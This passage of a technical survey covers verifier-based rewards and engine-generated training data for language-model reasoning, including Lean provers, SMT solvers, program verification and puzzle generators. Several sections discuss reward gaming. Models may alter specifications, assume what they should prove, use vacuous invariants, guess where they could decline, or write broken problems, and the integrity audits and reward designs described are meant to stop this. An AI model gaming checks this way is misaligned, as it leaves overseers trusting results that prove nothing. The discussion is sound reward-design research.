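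A program called the matchmaker selects which statement to attempt. It favours statements that AlphaProof has not solved or solves only sometimes, and allots more search to a statement after repeated failed attempts. The search builds a tree, starting from the theorem alone. In each round it follows the tree downwards, preferring branches that look close to completion, to which the network assigns a high probability, or that it has rarely visited. At the end of the branch, the network suggests several tactics and Lean runs them. The search drops the tactics that fail and adds a new proof state for each one that works. The network's estimate for each new state is then used to update the estimates along the path above it.

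Some tactics split a goal in two. For example, a proof that n² + n is even can treat even n and odd n separately, and it is complete only when both cases are proved. AlphaProof works first on the case that looks harder, because the longest branch determines how long the proof takes. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rebuilds the method with open data and code. Its reward is minus the depth of the finished proof tree, which favours short proofs that divide the work between branches. If the split takes one tactic, the even case takes two and the odd case takes three, then the tree has depth 4 and the reward is −4, although the proof contains six tactics.

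Each verified proof or disproof becomes training data for the network, which then proves or disproves harder statements and produces more data. Lean removes invalid steps during the search and checks finished proofs so that the network learns only from valid ones.

For problems that remain unsolved, DeepMind added a further stage called test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and versions with a changed assumption. AlphaProof then runs its training loop on the variants and the original together, sometimes for days. The weights change while the system is working on a user's problem, so training and inference are not separate phases as they usually are. This stage raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over extensive tree search alone.

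At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind reports that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

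According to Chen and Jiang, training AlphaProof took tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is Google's processor for machine learning), plus several more for each problem that needed test-time training. Kripner and Straka used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Their prover solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of formalised olympiad and undergraduate problems, with 16 attempts at each. That beat two older systems of the same design, which had used about 7 and 90 times as much computation. Provers built on large language models have much higher reported scores on the same test, 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small network with tree search could match a large language model given equal computation.

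### What has overtaken it

By 2026 a general-purpose language model could do most of this without a specialised proof network. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) connected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Lean without further training. The system proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench at about $0.17 each, and five of the six problems from each of the 2025 and 2026 olympiads. Three other systems, two of them running on the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, proved all six of the 2026 olympiad problems.

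Eureka uses Lean as a tool and a final check. The model writes Lean code, tests steps, reads the errors and revises, and its weights never change. The first attempt proved 85.7% of the PutnamBench problems, and restarting from the saved partial work raised this to 99.7%.

Lean may still be needed as a reward. DeepSeek has not disclosed whether Lean scored any of V4.1-Flash's training, so Eureka may be relying on a skill that a Lean reward produced. Other strong provers do train with a Lean reward. Seed-Prover 1.5, for instance, learned to call tools during training and solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

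DeepMind now uses AlphaProof as a component of a later system, described in *OEIS Open* (2026), in which Gemini agents write proof sketches with gaps and can call AlphaProof to fill a single gap. Ganguly and colleagues note that an agent in this line of work settled nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that a basic loop between a model and Lean settled the same nine, at greater cost on the hardest.

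### Credit within a proof

Most open provers use a simpler arrangement than AlphaProof's. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, the model writes a whole proof, the Lean compiler checks it, and the result becomes the reward for GRPO.

Lean's error messages contain more information than pass or fail. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) split each proof into tactics and found the first one Lean marks as an error. They treat that tactic and all later ones as wrong, because the later tactics build on an invalid step. In a failed proof, tactics before the error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. They subtract the group's average pass rate from each score and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, because that token names the tactic and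 so determines the next step.

In the earlier group of eight attempts with two successes, a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. If one of the failed attempts has five tactics and breaks at the third, its first two tactics get a further −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and its last three get a further −0.35. The valid steps in a failed proof are therefore discouraged only slightly less than the invalid ones. If all eight attempts fail, plain GRPO gives no signal, and the model learns only from the tactic scores of −0.05 and −0.1.

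Kim and Yun trained two provers with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 problems. The results for the first, STP-Lean, are percentages of problems solved:

| Reward | MiniF2F, Pass@32 | MiniF2F, Pass@64 | ProofNet, Pass@32 | ProofNet, Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Whole proof and tactics | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

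The combined reward did best on MiniF2F, but at 64 attempts it beat the whole-proof reward by only 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 test problems, and repeated measurements vary by up to a point. For the second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the margin was 0.4 points. Scoring tactics without the final verdict gave STP-Lean only 56.8% at 64 attempts, no better than without the training. A valid tactic need not bring the proof closer to completion, so a model can be rewarded for valid steps without proving anything.

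The time limit for each Lean check also affected what the model learned. A 5-second limit rejected too many valid proofs and gave the worst training results. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, possibly because discarding slow proofs pushed the model towards short ones.

### A solver for ordinary-language arguments

To use Lean as the reward, the model must write its attempts in Lean. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead used an SMT solver to check arguments about everyday statements. Its method, PROOF-R1, requires the model to write each step with the earlier statements it depends on, its conclusion and the rule of logic it applies. The solver receives those earlier statements and the negation of the conclusion. If it returns `unsat`, the conclusion follows from the earlier statements.

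Suppose the premises are that engineers have access, that managers have access, and that Alex is an engineer but not a manager. The step "Alex has access" passes if it cites the first rule. The step "Alex has no access, because Alex is not a manager" fails, since the cited statements do not rule out Alex having access in some other way. Later steps may rely only on the premises and on conclusions that have passed.

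A step scores 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if the solver does not confirm it, 0.3 if the solver confirms it but it misapplies the named rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it has none of these faults. The model also gets credit for a correct final answer, shared only among the steps that the answer depends on.

Removing one part of the reward at a time shows what each contributes. These are results on the harder problems of ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles, in percent:

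| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B: correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B: valid steps | Qwen3-8B: correct answers | Qwen3-8B: valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.9 | 19.4 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| Without step checks | 37.9 | 11.7 | 90.3 | 57.7 |
| Without the restriction to supporting steps | 41.4 | 16.7 | 89.6 | 85.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, removing the step checks from the reward lowered answer accuracy by about 2 points and step validity by more than 30. Rewarding answers alone can therefore produce a model that nearly always answers correctly but often reasons badly.

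The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy across all difficulty levels 3.2 points above the best of six alternatives, which included supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on answers alone. On Qwen3-8B, two untrained agents that call the model many times per question gave slightly more correct answers than the full method.

The valid-step figures call for some caution because the evaluation uses much the same checks as the reward. On another benchmark, FOLIO, the share of valid steps rose from 38.9% to 59.7%. This is stronger evidence, since some FOLIO proofs need rules about "all" and "some" that training never covered. All these benchmarks supply each premise as both a sentence and a formula, so the solver did not depend on a model's translation of the premises.

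### Counterexamples and the price of partial credit

In the experiments described so far, finer scoring helped or did no harm. But in an experiment on false statements, it did damage that showed up only in a test outside the training task.

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) took undergraduate theorems and dropped one assumption from each, which often makes the theorem false. The model has to give a counterexample as a one-line Python expression. A checker written for that theorem, using Z3 or Python's algebra library SymPy where needed, runs the expression and returns whether each remaining assumption holds and whether the conclusion fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checkers. An author reviewed 177 of the checkers' results by hand and judged 173 correct.

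A simple case is the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Without "greater than 2" it is false, and the only counterexample is 2. The team compared two reward formulas, which would score answers to this problem as follows:

| Model's answer | Is it prime? | Is it even? | Partial-credit reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.75 | 1 |
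| 3 | yes | no | 0.35 | 0 |
| Declines to answer | | | −0.20 | 0 |

Neither formula is ideal. The outcome reward depends only on the conclusion, so it gives full marks to the answer 4, although 4 is not prime. The evaluation counts such an answer as wrong.

The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked counterexamples, then trained copies with GRPO under each reward. It tested them on 201 false statements and also asked about 347 true theorems, which have no counterexample. The shares of correct responses in the main run were:

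| Model | Counterexample found, first try | True theorem recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| After imitation | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| After partial-credit reward | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| After outcome reward | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The model learned the form of a counterexample by imitation, but every example it saw involved a false statement. It then offered counterexamples to true theorems as well. When prompted to classify true theorems as true or false, it labeled 70% of them false. The collapse to zero recurred in all four training runs, and a second model, Gemma-3-4B, showed the same failure.

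Training with either reward repaired the counterexamples equally well. On true theorems, however, the outcome reward led by about 33 points on average over the four runs. Under partial credit, a wrong guess such as 3 earns 0.35 and declining earns −0.20, so the model learns to guess instead of declining. Under the outcome reward both earn 0, and the model kept declining when it found no counterexample. It also declined on 10% of the false statements, compared with 2% for the model trained with partial credit. The gap on true theorems is clear only with the prompt used in training. When the prompt explicitly asked whether the statement was true or false, the outcome reward led by 4 points on average and was behind in one run.

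Every statement in the reinforcement learning stage was also false, so the model recovered without seeing any true ones. This recovery depends on how the reward scores giving no answer. A developer who looked only at counterexamples would have judged the two rewards equal.

### Programs: tests and proofs of correctness

Later work followed DeepSeek-R1 in computing rewards by running code against tests, but tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. A program verifier instead takes a program and a specification, turns them into logical claims called proof obligations, and passes these to an SMT solver. If the solver proves them all, the program meets its specification on every input.

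The solver usually needs hints. For a loop, the programmer has to supply invariants, facts that hold before the loop and after every pass through it. For example, if a function searches a list for x from left to right, the key invariant is that no element before the current position equals x. The program runs without this invariant, but the verifier needs it to confirm that the function returns the first match.

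Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write provably correct programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and in Nagini, a verifier for Python. In annotation repair, the model gets a correct program and writes the missing verifier hints. In code generation, it gets only the specification and writes both the program and the hints. The model has up to 20 turns, during which it can run the verifier and see which proof obligations failed.

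The reward gives partial credit for obligations proved. For each category c, such as postconditions (what must be true when the program ends) or loop invariants, let N_c be the number of obligations the task requires and e_c the number that failed. Then

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c, and Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c,

where w_c is the category's weight. Suppose a code-generation task has three postconditions, with weight 1, and two preconditions, with weight 0.5. A program that fails one postcondition gets Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.78. The counts N_c are fixed before the attempt begins. Otherwise a model could give itself easy obligations, for instance with the invariant `true`, which always holds and proves nothing.

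Annotation repair also uses hidden probes, which are hints from a reference proof that the model never sees. The training program inserts each hint into the model's version as a claim to check. In the search example, one probe would test whether the model's own hints are enough to prove that no earlier element equals x. The program inserts probes as plain assertions instead of invariants. A verifier may rely on an invariant elsewhere in the proof, so a probe inserted as an invariant could help the attempt it is meant to test.

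A separate integrity audit looks for cheating. It checks that the specification has come back unchanged and that the model has not told the verifier to assume something it should have proved. The audit outranks the verifier:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A verified program with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete attempt | 0 to 1 |
| A program with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
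| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. The figures are the percentages of unseen Dafny tasks that the model completed:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
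| Reward of 1 or 0 | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Partial credit with audit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Imitation training again hurt performance. Partial credit made a large difference in code generation and almost none in annotation repair. Only annotation repair uses the hidden probes, so these results give little evidence that the probes helped. The team attributes the gain in code generation to groups in which every attempt fails, because the model can learn from these with partial credit but not with a reward of 1 or 0. That may be right, but the untrained model did about equally well on both tasks, so its average success rate can't explain why partial credit helped mainly in one.

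On Nagini tasks derived from real software projects, code generation rose from 56.3% to 100%. The team reports each run's best checkpoint as measured on the test tasks, which inflates the scores of every trained model but treats the competing rewards the same way. Part of the gain comes from a second model, trained only on annotation repair, that rewrites the hints in each submission. Without it, the Dafny code-generation score was 88.7% instead of 93.5%. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% on Dafny code generation and 95.4% on annotation repair.

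In a final experiment, the model also had to fix the software project. It wrote both a verified Nagini program describing the correct behaviour and a patch to the real code. The project's own tests, which the model never saw, determined the reward for the patch. The share of unseen issues fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. On training issues, it rose from 52.7% to 82.4%, so more than half of the improvement on training issues did not carry over to unseen ones. In the run without the helper, the share of unseen issues fixed showed no reliable upward trend.

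### The engines compared as rewards

| | Formal prover | SMT solver | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal within an attempt | Validity of each tactic, or the first error | A verdict on each step or proof obligation | A result for each test or condition |
| Time per check | Seconds | Depends on the formula | From a fraction of a second to minutes or more |
| What it can score | Mathematics and programs stated in its language | Claims that translate into its formulas | Anything that runs, on the inputs tried |

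A detailed signal matters most when success is rare. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success in about 66% of cases (0.95⁸), and a reward of 1 or 0 gives no signal in those cases. The experiments suggest that partial credit should measure progress that a correct solution would also have to make, and should not earn a bad guess more than an honest refusal. Ma and colleagues' reward meets the first condition by fixing the obligations in advance. It also penalises submitting nothing, which is reasonable when every task has a solution. Zouak and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained this way might become less likely to report that a specification cannot be met, though Ma and colleagues did not test this.

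The engine's speed is often a minor concern. Zouak and colleagues' checkers took a median of 132 milliseconds, and a complete reinforcement learning run took under nine hours on one consumer graphics card. In Eureka, where a large model does the reasoning, Lean took about 9% of the running time and the model 86%. Software tasks still require more resources because they need a sandbox for the whole attempt.

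A formal prover's range depends on what people have already formalised. Ganguly and colleagues tested Eureka on 450 graduate-level problems about random processes. It proved 97% of those stated with existing definitions, and 72% of those about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define. Program verification has a similar limit, because somebody has to write the specification. The median specification was 16 lines long in Ma and colleagues' Dafny tasks, and 117 lines in the tasks from real projects. Tests are much easier to write, which helps explain why developers of general-purpose models rely on them.

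### Does the reward add abilities?

All these rewards raised scores, but researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it produce more often the right answers it could already produce occasionally. Zouak and colleagues refer to a version of the second view in which the model mainly adapts to the expected format.

The argument for the second view is that the reward applies only to attempts the model produces, so a solution it never produces can't be reinforced. The counterargument is that training proceeds in many small steps. Success on easy problems changes the model's later attempts, which can help it solve harder problems, and partial credit can guide it before its first full success.

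The usual test of whether training adds new abilities or only makes a model more reliable compares Pass@k before and after training. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should score clearly higher with one attempt per problem, and the gap should close as the number of attempts grows. The test needs many attempts to be decisive, because a problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries gives a Pass@8 of 0.8% and a Pass@64 of 6%, so the model appears unable to solve it at either setting.

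Several of the results fit the view that training adds reliability:

- In the counterexample experiment, the imitation model found a counterexample at the first try for 35% of statements and within eight tries for 64%. Reinforcement with partial credit raised the first figure to 50% but the second only to 68%. The untrained model's Pass@8, 49%, was about the same as the trained model's Pass@1.
- Kim and Yun's trained STP-Lean solved 57.1% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts, while the untrained model solved 56.7% with 64. Training was worth roughly a doubling of attempts.
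- On FOLIO, PROOF-R1 raised average accuracy from 88.9% to 90.9% and left Pass@3 at 98.0%.

Other results are harder to explain this way. On ProofWriter, a third logic benchmark, PROOF-R1 raised Pass@3 from 90.7% to 98.0%, though the questions have few possible answers, so guessing can raise the score. Ma and colleagues' model completed 3% of the annotation-repair tasks from real projects before training and 69% after. Its success rate at generating verified Rust code also rose from 17% to 37%, although neither Rust nor its verifier appeared in training. Both of these comparisons used a single attempt per task, so they don't show what the untrained model could have done with more.

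AlphaProof provides the best evidence for new ability. Test-time training on variants of the problems raised the share it solved by 15 percentage points. Before that training, its network had failed to solve these additional problems with any search DeepMind tried, even though the searches were extensive and Lean removed every invalid step. A still longer search might have found some of the proofs, and the variants gave the network a great deal of new practice as well as a reward.

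The evidence therefore suggests that short training runs mainly make small language models more reliable, and that systems gain something beyond reliability when they train for weeks on problems that grow harder as they improve. Reliability is worth more when no engine is available to check the model's answers in use. With Lean, a user can keep sampling until a proof passes, as Eureka did with its restarts, so training mostly saves money. Without a checker, the user gets one attempt and can't tell whether it is right, so a rise in Pass@1 from 35% to 50% is a real gain even if the model learned nothing new.

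## Experiments with training data that engines generate or filter

An engine that supplies training data can run once, in advance, and developers can reuse the data for any number of models, whereas an engine that supplies the reward has to run throughout training. In the experiments on counterexamples and verified programs, models that imitated correct solutions got worse at part of their task, so the choice of examples matters as well as their correctness.

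Engines can create problems together with their solutions, filter what a language model proposes, label the individual steps of a model's solution, and produce records of their own runs that serve as training text. The training experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, except for AlphaGeometry, whose developers trained a network from scratch.

### Problems created together with their solutions

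In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry on computer-generated geometry proofs. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, each describing some points and lines. A deduction engine applied geometric and algebraic rules to each set and recorded every statement it could derive. It then traced each statement's derivation back to the premises it depended on. Those premises, the statement and the derivation formed one training example. More than 100 million examples remained after duplicates were removed.

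Trace-back also produces examples of proofs that add a point not in the problem, which is often the hard part of olympiad geometry. Suppose the random premises are a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal. This conclusion involves only A, B and C, but its derivation uses D. The program therefore moves D from the premises into the proof, which now begins by constructing the midpoint. About 9% of the examples include such a step.

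AlphaGeometry's engine first deduces what it can about a new problem. If that doesn't solve it, the language model suggests an extra point and the engine runs again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems. It solved 15 with points suggested by GPT-4, 18 with rules written by experts, and 25 with the trained model. All four systems used the same engine, so most of AlphaGeometry's lead comes from what its model learned from the generated proofs. With a model trained on a fifth of the data, the system solved 21.

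*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase from 54% to 84% in the share of International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems solved. The team improved the engine, data, language model and search together, so how much the data contributed is unknown. Generators have also grown in scale. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), the TongGeometry system extracted 6 billion problems, though its developers gave few technical details.

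Few subjects yield so many theorems from such a compact set of rules, and many later generators produce puzzles instead. For *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) assembled 35 kinds of logic task, such as Sudoku, ciphers and Minesweeper, and wrote their own generators for 33 of them. Each task has a program that checks answers, and most generators have difficulty settings, such as grid size. The team capped the difficulty at the hardest settings where DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini still succeeded at least once in ten attempts. After reinforcement learning on 33,000 of these puzzles, Qwen2.5-32B solved 52.9% of new ones, up from 1.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model never solved any puzzles of eight kinds, even at easier settings, so the team removed those kinds from its training.

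*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 problem generators covering algebra, graphs, games and logic. Their difficulty settings greatly affect accuracy. On the graph problems, o3-mini scored 34 percentage points lower at the hard setting than at the easy one.

### How a solver guarantees a single answer

Many checkers compare the model's answer with a stored one. If a puzzle has a second solution, such a checker will wrongly reject it. A solver can test for a second solution by finding one solution, forbidding it, and searching again.

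Take a race between Ann, Ben and Cal with no ties, and the clue that Ann finished ahead of Ben. The solver might return the order Ann, Ben, Cal. The generator then adds the constraint that this exact order is not allowed and runs the solver again. A second solution turns up, so the generator adds another clue:

| Clues | First solution | Result after forbidding it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann finished ahead of Ben | Ann, Ben, Cal | Ann, Cal, Ben: more than one solution |
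| Ann finished ahead of Ben; Ben was not last | Ann, Ben, Cal | `unsat`: exactly one solution |

The same test shows whether a clue is redundant. Removing the first clue leaves four possible orders and removing the second leaves three, so neither is redundant. If the second search returns `unknown`, another solution may exist, so the generator has to discard the puzzle or add clues.

*Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025) applies this method to Sudoku on a 6×6 grid. Z3 completes a partly filled grid, then the generator removes numbers in random order as long as Z3 confirms that the solution is still unique. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) instead adds clues until one solution remains, then deletes redundant ones. The guarantee of a unique solution applies to the formal clues, not to the English text the model reads, so a separate program reads the clues back from the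 finished question and two solvers confirm the answer.

Solvers can also certify that a problem has no solution. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) used SAT solvers to sort random graphs by whether a route can visit every point exactly once, which produced both solvable and unsolvable questions. Such data might have helped in the counterexample experiment, where every training example had an answer and the model learned to always give one.

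Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) built *MathConstraint* as a benchmark and did not train on its problems. Their generator chooses settings for one of 39 kinds of combinatorial problem, such as colouring a graph so that neighbouring points differ, and a solver determines whether a solution exists. To grade an answer, the checker adds it to the original constraints and runs the solver again, so any valid solution passes and problems need not have unique answers. About 31% of the 329 problems have no solution, and the model must recognise this. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.5, answered 66.9% correctly without tools.

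### Filtering what a model proposes

When no generator exists, a language model can propose candidates and an engine can discard the bad ones. In rejection sampling, the developer samples many attempts and trains only on those the engine accepts. Expert iteration repeats this, sampling each round from the model produced by the previous one. AlphaProof trained on 80 million translated statements in a large loop of this general kind.

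A proof that Lean accepts is valid but may be hard to read. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) cite a Seed-Prover solution to one olympiad problem that runs to 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as the same argument in ordinary language. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten such proofs, without using human examples of shortening.

An experiment in shortening proofs first required a supply of proofs. A model turned written solutions into Lean outlines with gaps, and each step became a separate theorem, 518,000 in all. Removing the trivial ones left 307,000, of which Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000, or 47%. The rest were dropped, whether they were false, badly translated or too hard. Rejection sampling therefore biases a dataset towards theorems that existing models can already prove.

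In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean checked them. The team kept the shortest valid version and trained on it only if it was at least 20% shorter than the original, because otherwise the model might have learned to make trivial cuts. These are the average reductions in proof length, in percent:

| Training | MiniF2F, one attempt | MiniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
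|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| One round | 33.4 | 67.0 | 5.2 | 22.5 |
| Two rounds | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning did best with a single attempt, and expert iteration did best with 32. On PutnamBench with 32 attempts, reinforcement learning lost most of the gains from the first two rounds. Its attempts had become more alike, so taking more of them helped less. A developer who plans to sample many attempts and keep the best may therefore prefer expert iteration.

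In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Gu and colleagues trained one model on shortened proofs and another on the unshortened versions. The first did 2% better on MiniF2F, which is about five of the 244 problems if the figure is in percentage points. An improvement makes sense, because a filter for correctness leaves useless steps in long proofs, and a model that imitates those proofs learns the useless steps too.

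An engine can also check problems that a model invents. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write integrals and another to solve them. The first copy must supply an answer with each integral, and SymPy checks the answer by differentiating it. One generated problem was to integrate (eˣ(2x + 1) − 1)/(2√x). The answer, √x(eˣ − 1), is easy to check this way, though finding it takes some insight.

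The setter's reward is

R = V · (1 − Acc),

where V is 1 if SymPy confirms the answer and 0 otherwise, and Acc is the solver's success rate. A valid problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. Without the factor V, a problem with a wrong answer would earn close to 1, because the solver would almost never match it, and the setter would learn to write broken problems.

The solver's first-try score on competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0% over three rounds. Ordinary GRPO reached 38.8%, and R-Zero, a self-play method without an independent verifier, reached 30.5%. Lai and colleagues used a language model as the verifier for general mathematics problems, which SymPy could not check, and the average score still rose from 56.8% to 69.0%.

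### Statements that compile but change the meaning

Much of the training data for Lean provers starts with autoformalisation. Many pipelines discard statements that don't compile, but this filter misses statements that compile but differ in meaning from the original.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translations of 227 statements from university textbooks were faithful as well as compilable. A translation was accepted only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For translations by the two newest models, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

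| Translator | Compiles (%) | Accepted as faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean feedback, search and a drafting model | 87.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0 | 83.3 |

Three smaller models built for translation into Lean reached only 10.1% to 13.8% faithful.

One failure began with a textbook theorem that a nonempty set of invertible matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. The Lean version compiled, but it left out the requirement that the matrices be invertible, which made the theorem false. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the remaining conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

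Feedback from Lean widened the gap between statements that compiled and statements that judges accepted as faithful. Averaged over the other tools, it raised the share that compiled by 49.3 percentage points but the share accepted as faithful by only 27.2. A model that revises until the errors stop can end up changing the claim. With feedback on, the judges accepted 82.9% of statements finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. A developer could use the number of repair steps as an extra filter that takes little extra computation.

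The harm from a bad translation depends on its use. AlphaProof could still train on mistranslated statements. But a translation that doesn't match its source is a wrong example for a model learning to translate, and in a published proof it misleads readers.

Human reviewers mostly agreed with the two-judge filter. In an audit of random samples from another system, they agreed with it in 54 of 59 cases and confirmed 95.7% of the translations it accepted. They also confirmed real errors in 54 of the 67 compiling translations from the GPT-5.2 agent that the filter had rejected. But for the newest models, a review by two other language models found real errors in only 4 of 54 rejections. The newest models' true fidelity is therefore probably well above 83%, although one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly judging its own work.

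A fixed filter becomes less useful as translators improve. If a share e of the compiling translations is wrong, and the judge accepts a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the right ones, then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a judge misses 10% of bad translations and rejects 10% of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it discards 270 bad and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it discards 9 bad and 99 good ones, and only 8% of its rejections are correct. The review found that GPT-5.2 often rejected equivalent translations with unusual wording, so filtering a strong translator's output this way may mainly remove variety.

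Lean can help here by proving that two translations imply each other. Zhang and colleagues proved this for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations, and the proof search was inconclusive for the rest. Two equivalent translations can still share a mistake. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that scores from FormalAlign, a model trained to rate how well a translation matches its source, can reduce human review but do not prove that the meanings agree. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for advanced mathematics, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is faithful.

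### Labels for single steps

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution, not only the result. Training one requires many steps labelled right or wrong. Human labels are expensive, and people often disagree about them. A common automatic method labels a step by having a language model continue the solution from it several times and counting how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This takes many model calls, and the labels are noisy because a model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one.

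Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, got the labels from Z3 and Isabelle instead. A language model wrote solutions to formal problems in a format the engines could read, and the engines checked each step. As in PROOF-R1, Z3 looks for a case in which the cited statements are true and the conclusion is false. For example, if the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", Z3 accepts a step that derives B from A and "A implies B". If the solution then derives C from B and "A implies B", Z3 returns `sat`, because B can be true while C is false. The step is wrong because it cites the wrong premise, even though C follows from the full set.

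The team collected 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict the labels. This training on formulas also improved the models' scoring of ordinary mathematical text, where neither engine can be used directly. The chance that a model scored a randomly chosen correct step above an incorrect one, which is 50% for guessing, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

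The gain in final-answer accuracy was much smaller. When the models chose the best of seven solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. Finding errors helps only if the seven include both right and wrong answers. The formal labels may also have made the models too strict. One solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, but Llama's score for that step fell from 1.00 before training to 0.68 after it.

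Kamoi and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to fine-tune language models directly on symbolic proofs, which improved ordinary reasoning very little. They attribute this to the fact that training a model to write formulas changes its style, whereas a process reward model always outputs the same two labels.

### Records of a program running

A record of an interpreter's run can also become training text. If a program sets `total` to 0 and then adds the squares of 2 and 3, the record lists `total` as 0, then 4, then 13. Such text shows what the code does at each step, which the source code alone leaves implicit.

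Meta trained its Code World Model (2025) on structured, line-by-line records of Python programs' execution. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, had a language model rewrite similar records as prose explanations. They discarded explanations whose final output differed from the program's actual output, but an explanation with a wrong intermediate step could still pass. This left about 80 million explanations of ordinary Python functions and 115,000 of competition programs.

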